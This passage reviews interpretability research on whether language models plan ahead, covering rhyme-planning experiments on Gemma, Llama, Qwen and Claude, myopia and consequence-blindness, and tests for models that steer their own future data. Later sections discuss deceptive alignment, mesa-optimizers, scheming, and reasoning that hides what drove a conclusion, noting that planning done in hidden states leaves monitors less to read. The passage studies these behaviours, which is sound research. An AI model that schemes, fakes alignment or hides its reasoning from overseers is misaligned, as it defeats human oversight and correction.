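Subject matter could also explain the first part of the result. First lines that end in "light" are often about the moon, the dark or the morning, and a second line on the same subject is more likely to end in "night" or "bright" whether or not the model planned it. The steering result is better evidence of planning, because the first line then belongs to another rhyme family and its subject doesn't make the target rhyme more likely. But the steering vector comes from an average over lines that end in particular words, so it may also carry some of their usual subject matter, and a vector for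 rhymes with "light" might make the model write about light. Maar et al. reduced this risk by balancing the words in some of the training sets, but did not measure how much of the effect comes from the subject.

The base models are the best evidence of what next-token training can produce. All of them passed the regeneration test, and steering on the last word changed their rhymes, though only weakly in the two worst rhymers. Models can therefore adapt a line to its rhyme without instruction tuning, although tuning strengthens the effect. All the planning measures rise with basic rhyming ability, so the tuned models' advantage may come partly from more consistent rhyming.

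### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

The model writes the end of the second line many tokens after the steering, so some mechanism must carry the rhyme information forward. In the tuned version of Gemma2 9B, Maar et al. traced most of this transfer to two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They steered at the line break, found points in the second line where the steered and unsteered models would continue differently, and recorded the two heads' outputs under steering. They then copied those outputs into a run of the model without steering.

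The measure is the difference in score between the first token of the steered continuation and the first token of the unsteered one. For the line about enduring every trick, steering toward another rhyme favored "sun and rain":

| | Score difference |
|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 |
| Two heads' outputs copied in | 4.61 |
| Full steering | 5.48 |

Copying the heads moved the difference by 7.21 out of a total of 8.08, or 89%. In the other three examples, the share was 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% case, the difference stayed slightly below zero after copying, so the model still preferred its original continuation. These four examples show that the two heads can carry much of the rhyme, but they are too few to give a good estimate of the average share.

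Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They make a significant difference only at certain points, usually toward the end of the line. The MLPs in the later layers then turn this information into predictions of particular words. The same heads contribute little when the model answers questions, so choosing an article to fit a coming noun and choosing words to fit a coming rhyme seem to use different parts of the network.

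### The last word or the line break

Claude represented the planned word at the line break, but Maar et al. could steer most open models only at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and tuned versions, where it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

Sparse autoencoder features are consistent with these results. In Gemma2 9B, one feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line ending in that rhyme, but not at the break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Maar et al. could not steer effectively at the line break, a similar feature is active on the rhyming words but not at the line break that follows them.

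*Where's the Plan?* reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, but don't specify whether they used base or tuned versions. First they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes on the state at the line break did better than probes on the state at the first word of the second line, though in the Qwen and Llama families the difference was clear only in the largest model. In the Gemma family the difference appeared at every size and grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

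They then used activation patching to test which states the models rely on. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They patched the activations at one position from the second prompt's run into the first's and counted how often the couplet then rhymed with "fear". In one case, the line that began "and hoped that" ended in "appear". The table gives the share of couplets that switched when they patched all layers at once.

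| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break, although a probe could read it there in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Size alone doesn't determine where a model stores its rhyme. Llama-3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma-3 27B, while Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, is smaller.

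Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3 27B showed that the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, a patch at the last word was very effective. Around layer 30 its effect dropped sharply, and the effect of a patch at the line break rose to a peak of 63%. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. To isolate this route, they changed only the last word's state and recorded what these heads wrote at the line break. Inserting those outputs into an otherwise normal run switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the peak. The same test with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

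These figures come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the 63% has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Steering vectors computed from 1,000 prompts reproduced the pattern in the largest model of each family.

Even Gemma-3 27B can get the rhyme from either the last word or the line break. When Maar et al. blocked its attention to both, it could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and planned well, though its regeneration scores were highest with both available. Patching a position supplies the wrong rhyme instead of just removing information, and in the later layers the model mostly followed the line break.

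### How Qwen-3 finishes a couplet

Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets and concluded that the models planned little of the line itself. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models of each size for the next line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of cases, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. For a line ending in "take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the smallest model's line did not rhyme.

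They then built transcoder graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, tracing back from the rhyming word. In the larger models, the graphs mostly describe improvisation with a good memory for the rhyme:

1. Features for the sounds of the rhyme are active at the end of the first line.
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
3. Toward the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
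4. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sounds forward.
5. The copied features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers multiplied the features from the third step by five near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes wrote several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they pushed the same features far below zero, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they had all completed correctly before.

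To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a substantial effect given their normal success rate of about 60%. The second line also diverged from the original earlier than random sampling alone would explain.

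They then tested whether the altered line suited its new ending. Suppose the original rhyme is with "stayed" and steering pushes the model toward "night". They took one second line written normally and one written under steering, deleted the last word of each, and had the model fill it in with the first line still in place and the steering still on. A line written toward "night" should make that rhyme easier to complete, but the models reached the new rhyme about equally often from both lines.

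With steering switched off, the models completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They completed their own original lines with it almost 100% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets that the model rhymed successfully. Overall, the wording that steering produced left both rhymes possible. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning, though the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models trend slightly toward it.

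A minority of the graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model contained features for a specific last word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". The model might use these features to plan a short phrase instead of a line. To test this, the researchers boosted such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. Boosting "dream" led to phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and had adapted the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen regard this as a possible early stage of a planning mechanism that larger models may use more reliably.

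### Is a changed rhyme a plan?

The studies agree on forward planning. In all of them, changing the hidden states around the end of the first line changed the rhyme the model wrote several tokens later. The effect appeared in Claude and the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, in both base and tuned models, and with three kinds of intervention.

How much planning this involves depends on where the change was made. The hidden state at "brick" represents the sound of "brick" whether or not the model has planned the next line, and any method of rhyming has to use that sound. Steering at this token in an early layer may do little more than replace the word that the second line has to rhyme with. A model that did no planning and used "brick" only when choosing the last word would respond the same way. Similarly, in the model that counts in twos, changing the current number changes every later one.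 Four of the five sample completions that Ma and Rui print come from patches in the first few layers, which is nearly the same as editing the prompt.

A line break has no sound, so a rhyme represented there must have come from earlier tokens. This makes the results for Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B somewhat stronger evidence of planning. But the models may have stored only the sound to match, and not yet a particular word. Maar et al. found much weaker effects when they tried to steer toward a single word. After a first line ending in "tight", they steered at the line break to make the second line end in "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

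The "rabbit" features in Claude go further, because "rabbit" appears nowhere in the prompt. They represent a particular future word, as look-ahead in the strict sense requires. For the open models, the evidence that they plan a line depends mainly on whether the words in the middle of the line prepare for the rhyme, and the results on this conflict.

### Why the tests of backward planning disagree

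Maar et al. found backward planning in every model they tested, including the Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in Qwen3 models of similar size. Both studied the same model family, so the disagreement must come from differences between their experiments.

| | Maar et al. | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line to continue | An instruction to write only the next line |
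| First lines | Ten rhyme families, such as *-ing* and *-ight* | 43 topics, any rhyme |
| Steering | Difference between average hidden states | Transcoder features for the rhyme sounds |
| When the model fills in the last word | First line deleted, no steering | First line present, steering on |
| Compared with | How often other rhymes occur by chance | The model's original second line |

The last two differences probably matter most. In the test by Maar et al., only the second line can suggest the rhyme, so even a slight preference in its wording shows up as a rate above chance. In the test by Hanna and Ameisen, the model is still trying to rhyme while it fills the gap. It can find a rhyme for "night" after many different beginnings, which can hide a small advantage in one of them. Suppose steering changes the wording of a line enough to raise the chance of the new rhyme from 3% to 10% when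 the model reads the line alone. The first test would detect this easily, but in the second the model might reach the rhyme about 40% of the time from either the steered or the unsteered line.

The two results are therefore compatible if models adapt their lines to the rhyme a little, but not enough to make much difference to whether they succeed. This would be a weak form of backward planning, more than an improviser would show but less than Lindsey and colleagues describe in Claude, where the planned word changed the structure of the line. Subject matter may also have influenced the regeneration test, which could account for some of the difference. In that case, the models would be planning even less.

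The steering methods may contribute as well. Hanna and Ameisen describe their rule for selecting rhyme features as precise but say it finds only a moderate share of the relevant ones. Some of the original rhyme would then survive the intervention, and the model would have been writing toward two rhymes at once. An average over 85 lines, by contrast, captures whatever distinguishes two rhyme families, including information that no single feature represents.

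The prompts could also matter because they determine what separates the two lines. In a plain couplet, the separator is a line break, and Claude and the two Gemma models keep a usable copy of the rhyme there. When a user asks a chatbot for the next line, the separator is instead the markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply. If a tuned Qwen-3 model prepared its line at one of those markers, an intervention at the end of the first line would affect the plan only indirectly. None of the four studies steered at these markers.

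Model family still affects how well a model rhymes and where it stores the rhyme. The tuned Gemma3 1B rhymes slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B, although it has about an eighth of the parameters. This is possibly because Gemma's larger vocabulary has single tokens for about 70% of the rhyming words in the dataset, compared with 51% for Qwen and Llama, which might help it learn how words sound. To check whether this difference explained their main results, Maar et al. kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, and the results barely changed.

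Hanna and Ameisen's test has not been applied to Gemma-3 27B, the open model with the best evidence of a rhyme stored at the line break. If Gemma's steered lines made the new rhyme easier to complete, Qwen-3's result would look like a limitation of that model family. If they did not, the wording changes that Maar et al. measured would probably be too slight to help the model finish its rhyme.

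## Whether looking ahead serves anything beyond accurate prediction

A model that fits a line of verse to its rhyme predicts couplets better than one that doesn't, so even clear evidence of planning doesn't show that a model does more than predict. Anyone who claims that planning serves something more has to specify what, and there are at least three candidates.

| What the model might do | Effect on its total next-token loss in training |
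|---|---|
| Predict this token slightly worse in order to predict later tokens better | Lowers it |
| Give a token more probability than it deserves because of the text it leads to | Raises it |
| Pursue an aim that outlasts the text, such as influencing how people later train or use it | None, as long as its predictions stay the same |

If a model gave a token extra probability because of the text likely to follow it, the model would in effect direct the text. It would do so without the outside intervention used in steering experiments.

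### Three meanings of short-sightedness

AI safety researchers have discussed these possibilities under the name *myopia*. Many hoped that a short-sighted system would be safer, because it would have no reason to deceive people now for a later benefit. But "myopia" can refer to three different properties.

A system is short-sighted in its thinking if it doesn't represent the future at all. Base models are not short-sighted in this sense, since choosing between "a" and "an" already gives them a reason to represent a later noun.

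A system can also be short-sighted by valuing only the accuracy of its next prediction. Next-token training doesn't optimize for this either, since it also rewards computations that help only with later tokens.

Training on existing text is *consequence-blind*, meaning that the model's outputs have no effect on the data it is trained on. A system that ignored the effects of its outputs would have no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off as a means to some other end, though it could still write a story in which a character does both.

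Consequence-blindness is the strongest argument against hidden aims, but it is a property of the training process. The trained model could still have properties that the training did not select for.

### Accuracy now against accuracy later

Suppose a text has three parts. One component of a network reads the opening and passes on a summary. Another uses the summary to predict the middle, and a third uses the summary and the true middle to predict the ending. The summary has room for only one fact. Leaving out the fact that helps predict the middle raises the loss on the middle by 0.2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and leaving out the fact that helps predict the ending raises the loss on the ending by 0.7. Training will keep the fact that helps predict the ending, so the network will predict the middle 0.2 nats worse than it could have.

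When researchers and other commenters debated this trade-off in 2023, some asked whether it would persist in a model with unlimited capacity. It would not, because a network whose summary has room for both facts loses nothing by keeping both. The same holds for whole texts, since a single ideal predictor has the lowest possible loss at every token. The trade-off exists only because real networks have limited room and computation.

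Real models are far from ideal, so the trade-off may matter in practice. The only direct measurement, a local myopia bonus of 0.02 in GPT-2, suggests that the trade-off is small in that small model. The myopia gap grew with size in the Pythia models, but a large gap doesn't imply a large trade-off.

Where the trade-off exists, it affects how much of the network's computation goes into the current prediction, but the network gains nothing by distorting that prediction. In the example, a component that gave the wrong probabilities for the middle would not help the third component, which receives the true middle whatever the prediction was. In a transformer, the last layer's output at each position feeds only the prediction at that position, so later positions can't use it. A network that prepares for later tokens may therefore estimate the next one less accurately, but it still does best by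 outputting that estimate unchanged.

### Why training on fixed text does not reward directing it

The argument that next-token training gives a model no reason to direct its text has four premises:

1. Training judges the model only by its next-token loss on a collection of text.
2. The text already exists, so the probabilities that the model gives to one token do not change which tokens come next.
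3. The model reads the true text at every position, so its prediction at one token is not an input to its later predictions.
4. The expected loss at a token is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows that context.

The first three premises imply that later losses do not depend on the probabilities the model gives to the current token. The fourth implies that any departure from the true frequencies raises the loss at that token. Directing the text therefore raises the current loss without lowering later ones, so training pushes against it.

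For example, suppose two continuations are equally common after some phrase. One leads into an easily predicted passage on which the model's total loss is 0.1 nats, and the other leads into a difficult passage on which it is 5 nats. A model that optimized for low future loss might seem to benefit from favoring the easy continuation.

| Probabilities (easy / difficult) | Loss at this token | Expected later loss | Total |
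|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.55 | 3.243 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.204 | 2.55 | 3.754 |

The later loss is the average of 0.1 and 5 in both rows, because half of the training texts continue with the difficult passage whatever the model predicted. Favoring the easy continuation therefore adds 0.511 nats without reducing the later loss. If the model were generating the text, choosing the easy continuation with probability 0.9 would lower the expected later loss to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59, but this reduction never occurs during training on fixed text.

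The penalty is much weaker for small distortions. Moving the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 in the example raises the expected loss by only about 0.0002 nats. A model that did this at a thousand evenly balanced choices would add 0.2 nats to its total loss and make about ten more choices in the favored direction when generating text. Training could therefore easily fail to remove a slight bias. But by the same argument, training does nothing to create one, so any bias that remained should be an ordinary error, with no general tendency toward easy text.

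### Where the premises fail

The premises fail completely in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the text and is trained on a score for the result. Suppose that raters give 1 point to any text that takes the easy continuation and 0 to any other. The expected score then equals the probability of the easy continuation, so training pushes that probability from 0.5 toward 1, however common the difficult continuation is in human writing. Looking ahead can help such a model raise its score, which may have little to do with accurate prediction.

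The premises can also fail when training uses the ordinary next-token loss. Murphy and a co-author note that OpenAI tuned most of the early InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 that follow instructions) on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Each answer was fixed text by the time the model trained on it, but raters had chosen which model outputs to keep by judging whole answers. Suppose a model writes easy and difficult texts equally often, and raters keep every easy text but only half of the difficult ones. Two-thirds of the remaining texts are then easy, so the next round of training will teach the model to choose the easy continuation with probability 0.67.

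Training a model on its own outputs without any selection, by contrast, doesn't change it on average. A model that gives the easy continuation a probability of 0.9 will write it in about 900 of every 1,000 texts, so the best prediction across all 1,000 is still about 0.9. Chance differences between samples can make the model drift, but in no preferred direction.

A preference for easy text can appear if an outer process chooses between copies of the model. Suppose a developer lets each copy generate its own training text and keeps the copy with the lowest loss. A copy that chooses the easy continuation with probability 0.5 would have a loss of 3.243 on its own text. A copy that chooses it with probability 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.92, with 0.325 at the choice and 0.59 afterward. The developer would keep the second copy, even though no single training step would have rewarded its preference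 for easy text.

The post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* reports that, in small test environments, supervised learning inside an outer loop that adjusts the learning process can produce systems that act to influence their future data. More surprisingly, one form of reinforcement learning that counts only the immediate reward can do the same. A training method that looks short-sighted at each step can therefore still favor far-sighted systems.

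Training data from the web now includes a lot of text by earlier language models, which is a milder exception. A new model's predictions can't change that text during its own training run, so the fixed-text argument still applies. But the new model will learn to imitate its predecessors, including any habits they got from reinforcement learning.

The argument is less clear for a model that treats the text in front of it as the work of a system like itself. If such a model predicts that systems like itself will produce the easy continuation 90% of the time, and it then does so, its prediction is accurate, but the same would be true at 50%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which rate the model should use. One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argued that text meant to manipulate people into giving an AI power would be a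 prediction error, because none of the sources that a model learns from would produce it. The commenter made an exception for a model that predicts its own output will appear in the training data.

### Testing whether a model directs its text

In 2022, Murphy and a co-author ran an early behavioral test on GPT-3 base models and their InstructGPT versions. Each prompt listed two answers, labeled A and B, and told the model to choose one at random. In the test prompts, one answer was an obscene rant full of conspiracy theories and the other was a friendly offer of help. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters. The letters themselves are harmless, so a model that avoided the letter for the rant might be looking ahead to the text that would follow.

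Across 1,088 such prompts, all four base models gave the two letters nearly equal odds on average. Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favored the letter for the friendly answer. In control prompts, where both answers were friendly or both were offensive, the tuned models showed only a slight preference for one letter. The prompts reuse about 32 answer pairs across about 25 templates, so the uncertainty is larger than the error bars show.

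Murphy and the co-author concluded that the test could not show that the tuned models were looking ahead, because a model might treat the letter A as bad when it stands next to offensive words. They designed a follow-up that compares prompts where the letter alone is a complete answer with prompts that describe a coin toss and require the model to repeat the chosen answer in full. A model that looks ahead should avoid the offensive option more strongly when it would have to write it out.

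A commenter on their post raised a more basic problem. If a prompt introduces a conversation in which an AI never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor will favor the friendly answer because that is how such a conversation goes. A model that avoids a bad ending therefore shows evidence of directing the text only if the preceding text doesn't already make that ending unlikely.

The result for the base models is also weaker evidence than it seems. A base model has no particular reason to avoid offensive text, which is common on the web. The fixed-text example suggests that if it favored any kind of text, it would favor text that is easy to predict. The researchers proposed a way to test this. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. In 9,999 cases, an ordinary English word follows. In the other case, a strange string of symbols follows, and then a long run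 of the letter "a", which is extremely easy to predict. A model that gave the strange string much more than its true probability of 0.01% might be directing the text toward the easy passage.

This test needs exact counts from the training data, which the researchers saw as its main difficulty, so it is more practical for base models with public training data, such as GPT-J. It would also need a control, because networks often misjudge the probability of rare tokens. The control could use strings that are just as rare but lead into text that is difficult to predict. If the model overestimated both kinds equally, the error would not depend on what came next. The researchers expected GPT-3 to pass. No such test on a base model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the claim that base models don't direct their text still rests mainly on the argument about training.

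In a post on HI-ADS, one of the researchers who devised the original test environments proposes a different test. HI-ADS stands for "hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift", meaning hidden rewards for changing one's own future data. In the test, a system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its current reward and raises its next one. A consequence-blind system that learns only from immediate rewards should never cooperate.

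Giving a pretrained language model this goal is difficult. Describing the game in a prompt would make the result depend on the wording, so the post's preferred method is to train the model further with immediate rewards in the test environment. If the model then cooperated with its future self, the researcher would treat this as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system and would suggest extreme caution. That seems too strong without a control, because the post also reports that training with immediate rewards can sometimes produce such behavior. Giving the same further training to a randomly initialized network would show whether pretraining was responsible.

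Even then, a capable model might recognize the test, especially as the paper that introduced it is probably in its training data. It might also cooperate because it is predicting a character who plans ahead. A commenter suggested looking for behavior that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts, since a character's aims should change with the prompt. The researcher suggested using situations very unlike the training data, perhaps in an invented language, so that simple imitation could not explain the result.

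### An aim that the loss cannot detect

The fixed-text argument describes which outputs training rewards, but more than one network can produce the same outputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) bases a well-known objection on this point. A learning process that searches for a good network may find one that is itself an optimizer, searching among possible outputs for those that score well on some internal objective. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective may agree with the training objective on the training data and differ elsewhere.

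The case that worries them most is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system does well in training because it expects that doing badly would lead people to change it. This requires three conditions: the system's objective must extend beyond a single training update, it must understand that training is selecting it for its behavior, and it must expect the threat of being changed to end eventually, for example after release.

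For a base model, the objection is that a network could predict perfectly throughout training while pursuing something else. Its loss would be the same as that of a network that aimed only to predict, so the gradient would not favor either, and no argument about the loss can rule this out. The post on HI-ADS also lists an inner optimizer among the speculative reasons why a pretrained model might fail the post's test.

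Next-token training seems unlikely to produce such a network, for two reasons. An internal objective that never affects the predictions uses capacity that could improve them, so training slightly disfavors it when capacity is limited. The network would also have to acquire the objective before the objective affected the loss, or acquire it for some other reason and then learn to keep it from affecting the predictions. These reasons are not decisive, because a network might develop general methods for pursuing goals if these help it predict people who pursue goals, and a small change could then turn those methods to a goal of its own.

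The planning experiments support the objection on one point. To pursue a hidden aim through its text, a system would have to represent an outcome before writing it and choose words that lead there. Steering experiments indicate that base models with 1 billion parameters or more have some of this ability for rhymes and articles, so the argument that a next-token predictor can't plan at all is no longer convincing. The Sokoban networks show that training by reward can produce much longer plans, although it is not clear that even they search in the strict sense Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

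The same experiments provide almost no evidence that the models have aims of their own. In each case, the target came from the context and changed with it. The first line set the rhyme, the description of a profession set the noun, and the question set the answer. A model with its own aim should show some constant preference across unrelated contexts, and none of these experiments looked for one. They also covered looking ahead by one token to one line of verse, whereas deceptive alignment requires an objective that lasts beyond training.

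### Whose plan is it?

Poets choose rhymes in advance, so a model that predicts poetry well has to take their plans into account. Suppose that after a certain first line, poets end the next line with "rabbit" 60% of the time and with "habit" 40%. Suppose also that "like a" appears in the middle of the line in 80% of the "rabbit" versions and 10% of the "habit" versions. The correct probability for "like a" is then

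0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

As in the accountant and bookkeeper example, a good predictor has to consider both endings, though a poet has usually settled on one. If the model had also settled on "rabbit", it would give "like a" a probability of 0.8, and its average loss for this choice would rise from 0.692 to 0.889. A model therefore predicts better if it represents the poet's possible plans without committing to one before the text reveals it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, which is consistent with this. But Claude is a tuned model, and the experiment did not compare the strength of the features with real poets' habits.

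On this account, the plan in a base model belongs to the author that the model is predicting. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, presents a more general version of this idea. It calls models trained in this way simulators, because running one repeatedly produces text as if some process in the world, possibly a person with goals, were writing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, a plain-language account of the essay, begins with the older expectation that AI would be an *agent* with a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, which it would pursue without further human intervention. In the simulator view, goals of that kind belong to the characters in the text. If a base model predicts a power-hungry character, the character's actions serve its own aims, and the model gains nothing from them.

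In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested a simple version of this on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small recurrent network only to predict the next part of the text, using 10,000 articles that did not name their authors.

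When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third, close to the equal shares in the training data. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it produced articles consistent with that author 89% of the time. The network therefore represented the author and used that representation to generate articles. It contradicted itself from one article to the next, so it had no consistent beliefs.

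Andreas uses a standard account of agents, in which beliefs and desires give rise to intentions, and intentions to actions. A language model has only the resulting text from which to infer what the writer probably wanted. He describes a result by Alec Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a recurrent network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without giving it any star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was positive, and separated positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews, so the unit represented the reviewer's intention to praise or criticize.

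A person usually starts writing with some intention, while a base model can begin without a settled author. Andreas gives the example of a model that has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then samples "sentient". The model must now predict text by an author who believes that root vegetables have feelings. One randomly sampled word has determined the author, whose beliefs the rest of the text follows. A plan can arise in the same way. If the model samples "like a" in the couplet, the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, and the model's later words will suit a rabbit even though nothing in the model had selected one beforehand.

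The plan can belong to the author without the model copying the author's thinking. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large primes can easily write the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. People may spend an hour on lyrics that a model has to predict word by word in a fixed number of steps. He compares the model to an actress who works out which mistakes her character will make without being prone to them herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if such models thought as humans do.

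This weakens any simple reading of the simulator view. The model may represent the poet's plan in a form quite different from the plan itself, and it may use methods that no poet uses. Its predictive abilities belong to the model, whichever character it is predicting, and they remain available when the character changes or when developers train the model further for a different purpose.

As one reader commented, Yudkowsky's title claims more than his argument supports. His examples show that the *training task* is prediction, not that the trained model is only a predictor. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting the specific belief that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also separates the task from the system. It compares language models to people, whose brains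 are also, on one level, predicting their next sensory input, though few would conclude that people aim only at accurate prediction.

The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a system's aims directly from its training task. But it is not evidence that base models have aims, because human brains evolved under selection for survival and reproduction as well as prediction. So the simulator view remains the simplest explanation of the planning found in base models. It explains why the plans change with the context and why the abilities differ so much between tasks. It could be wrong about a particular model, and the evidence against it would be an aim that stays the same whichever author the context suggests.

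Even if a plan belongs to a character the model is simulating and not to the model, it can still do harm when a program carries out what the model writes. Whether the aim is the character's would matter for predicting how the model behaves elsewhere, because a different prompt could remove that aim.

### What tuning and planning features suggest

Tuned models generally scored higher than base models on Maar et al.'s planning measures. Tuning could raise these scores in at least three ways. It may improve the underlying skill, such as rhyming. It may teach a model to commit to one answer, where a base model would spread its probability over many. Or, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, it may put more pressure on the model to plan if it includes training on the model's own output (*on-policy* training).

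The existing comparisons can't separate these explanations, because tuning changes the training data as well as the method. A clearer experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same subject matter, one on good answers written by others and the other by reinforcement learning on its own answers. If only the second copy planned further ahead, that would support the on-policy explanation. It would not show what the planning was for, although a higher score would be a natural candidate.

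The features involved in planning also offer little sign of a separate goal, since they represent words in general and not only planned ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have no general planning circuit. They think that a model learns to plan for one kind of case at a time, depending on how difficult and common the case is and how much it matters for the loss. This would explain why the same model can choose an article to suit the noun that follows and still plan little of a couplet. It is also what one would expect if planning developed because it improves prediction, since a general planner serving one goal should not depend so heavily on how often a kind of sentence appears in the training text.

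However, one would also expect to find ordinary features in a model with a hidden aim, if it represented that aim with its usual concepts. No special marker separates a planned word from one that is merely relevant, so anyone looking for a hidden plan would have to trace what the features cause.

Hanna and Ameisen connect this to *scheming*, in which a model secretly works toward goals its developers did not intend. Researchers have induced scheming in models and detected it by reading the reasoning the models wrote before acting. If a model could do the same planning in its hidden states, researchers would have less reasoning to read. Maar et al. cite a related finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). When the researchers biased instruction-tuned models toward a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar et al. interpret this as an unwritten plan for the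 answer shaping the explanation that precedes it. Here too, the prompt supplied the target, but the case shows that a model's written reasoning can omit what determined its conclusion.

To look for hidden goals more directly, Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broad action, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, instead of a single planned word. Researchers would find a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to the action and trace which features produced it. If advice on many unrelated subjects depended on the same unexpected feature, that would be evidence of an aim that did not come from the context. Such a test is difficult outside the companies that build large models, because few open transcoders exist for models of that size. Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters are not a substitute, because they had trouble with the more complex tasks where a hidden goal might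 matter.
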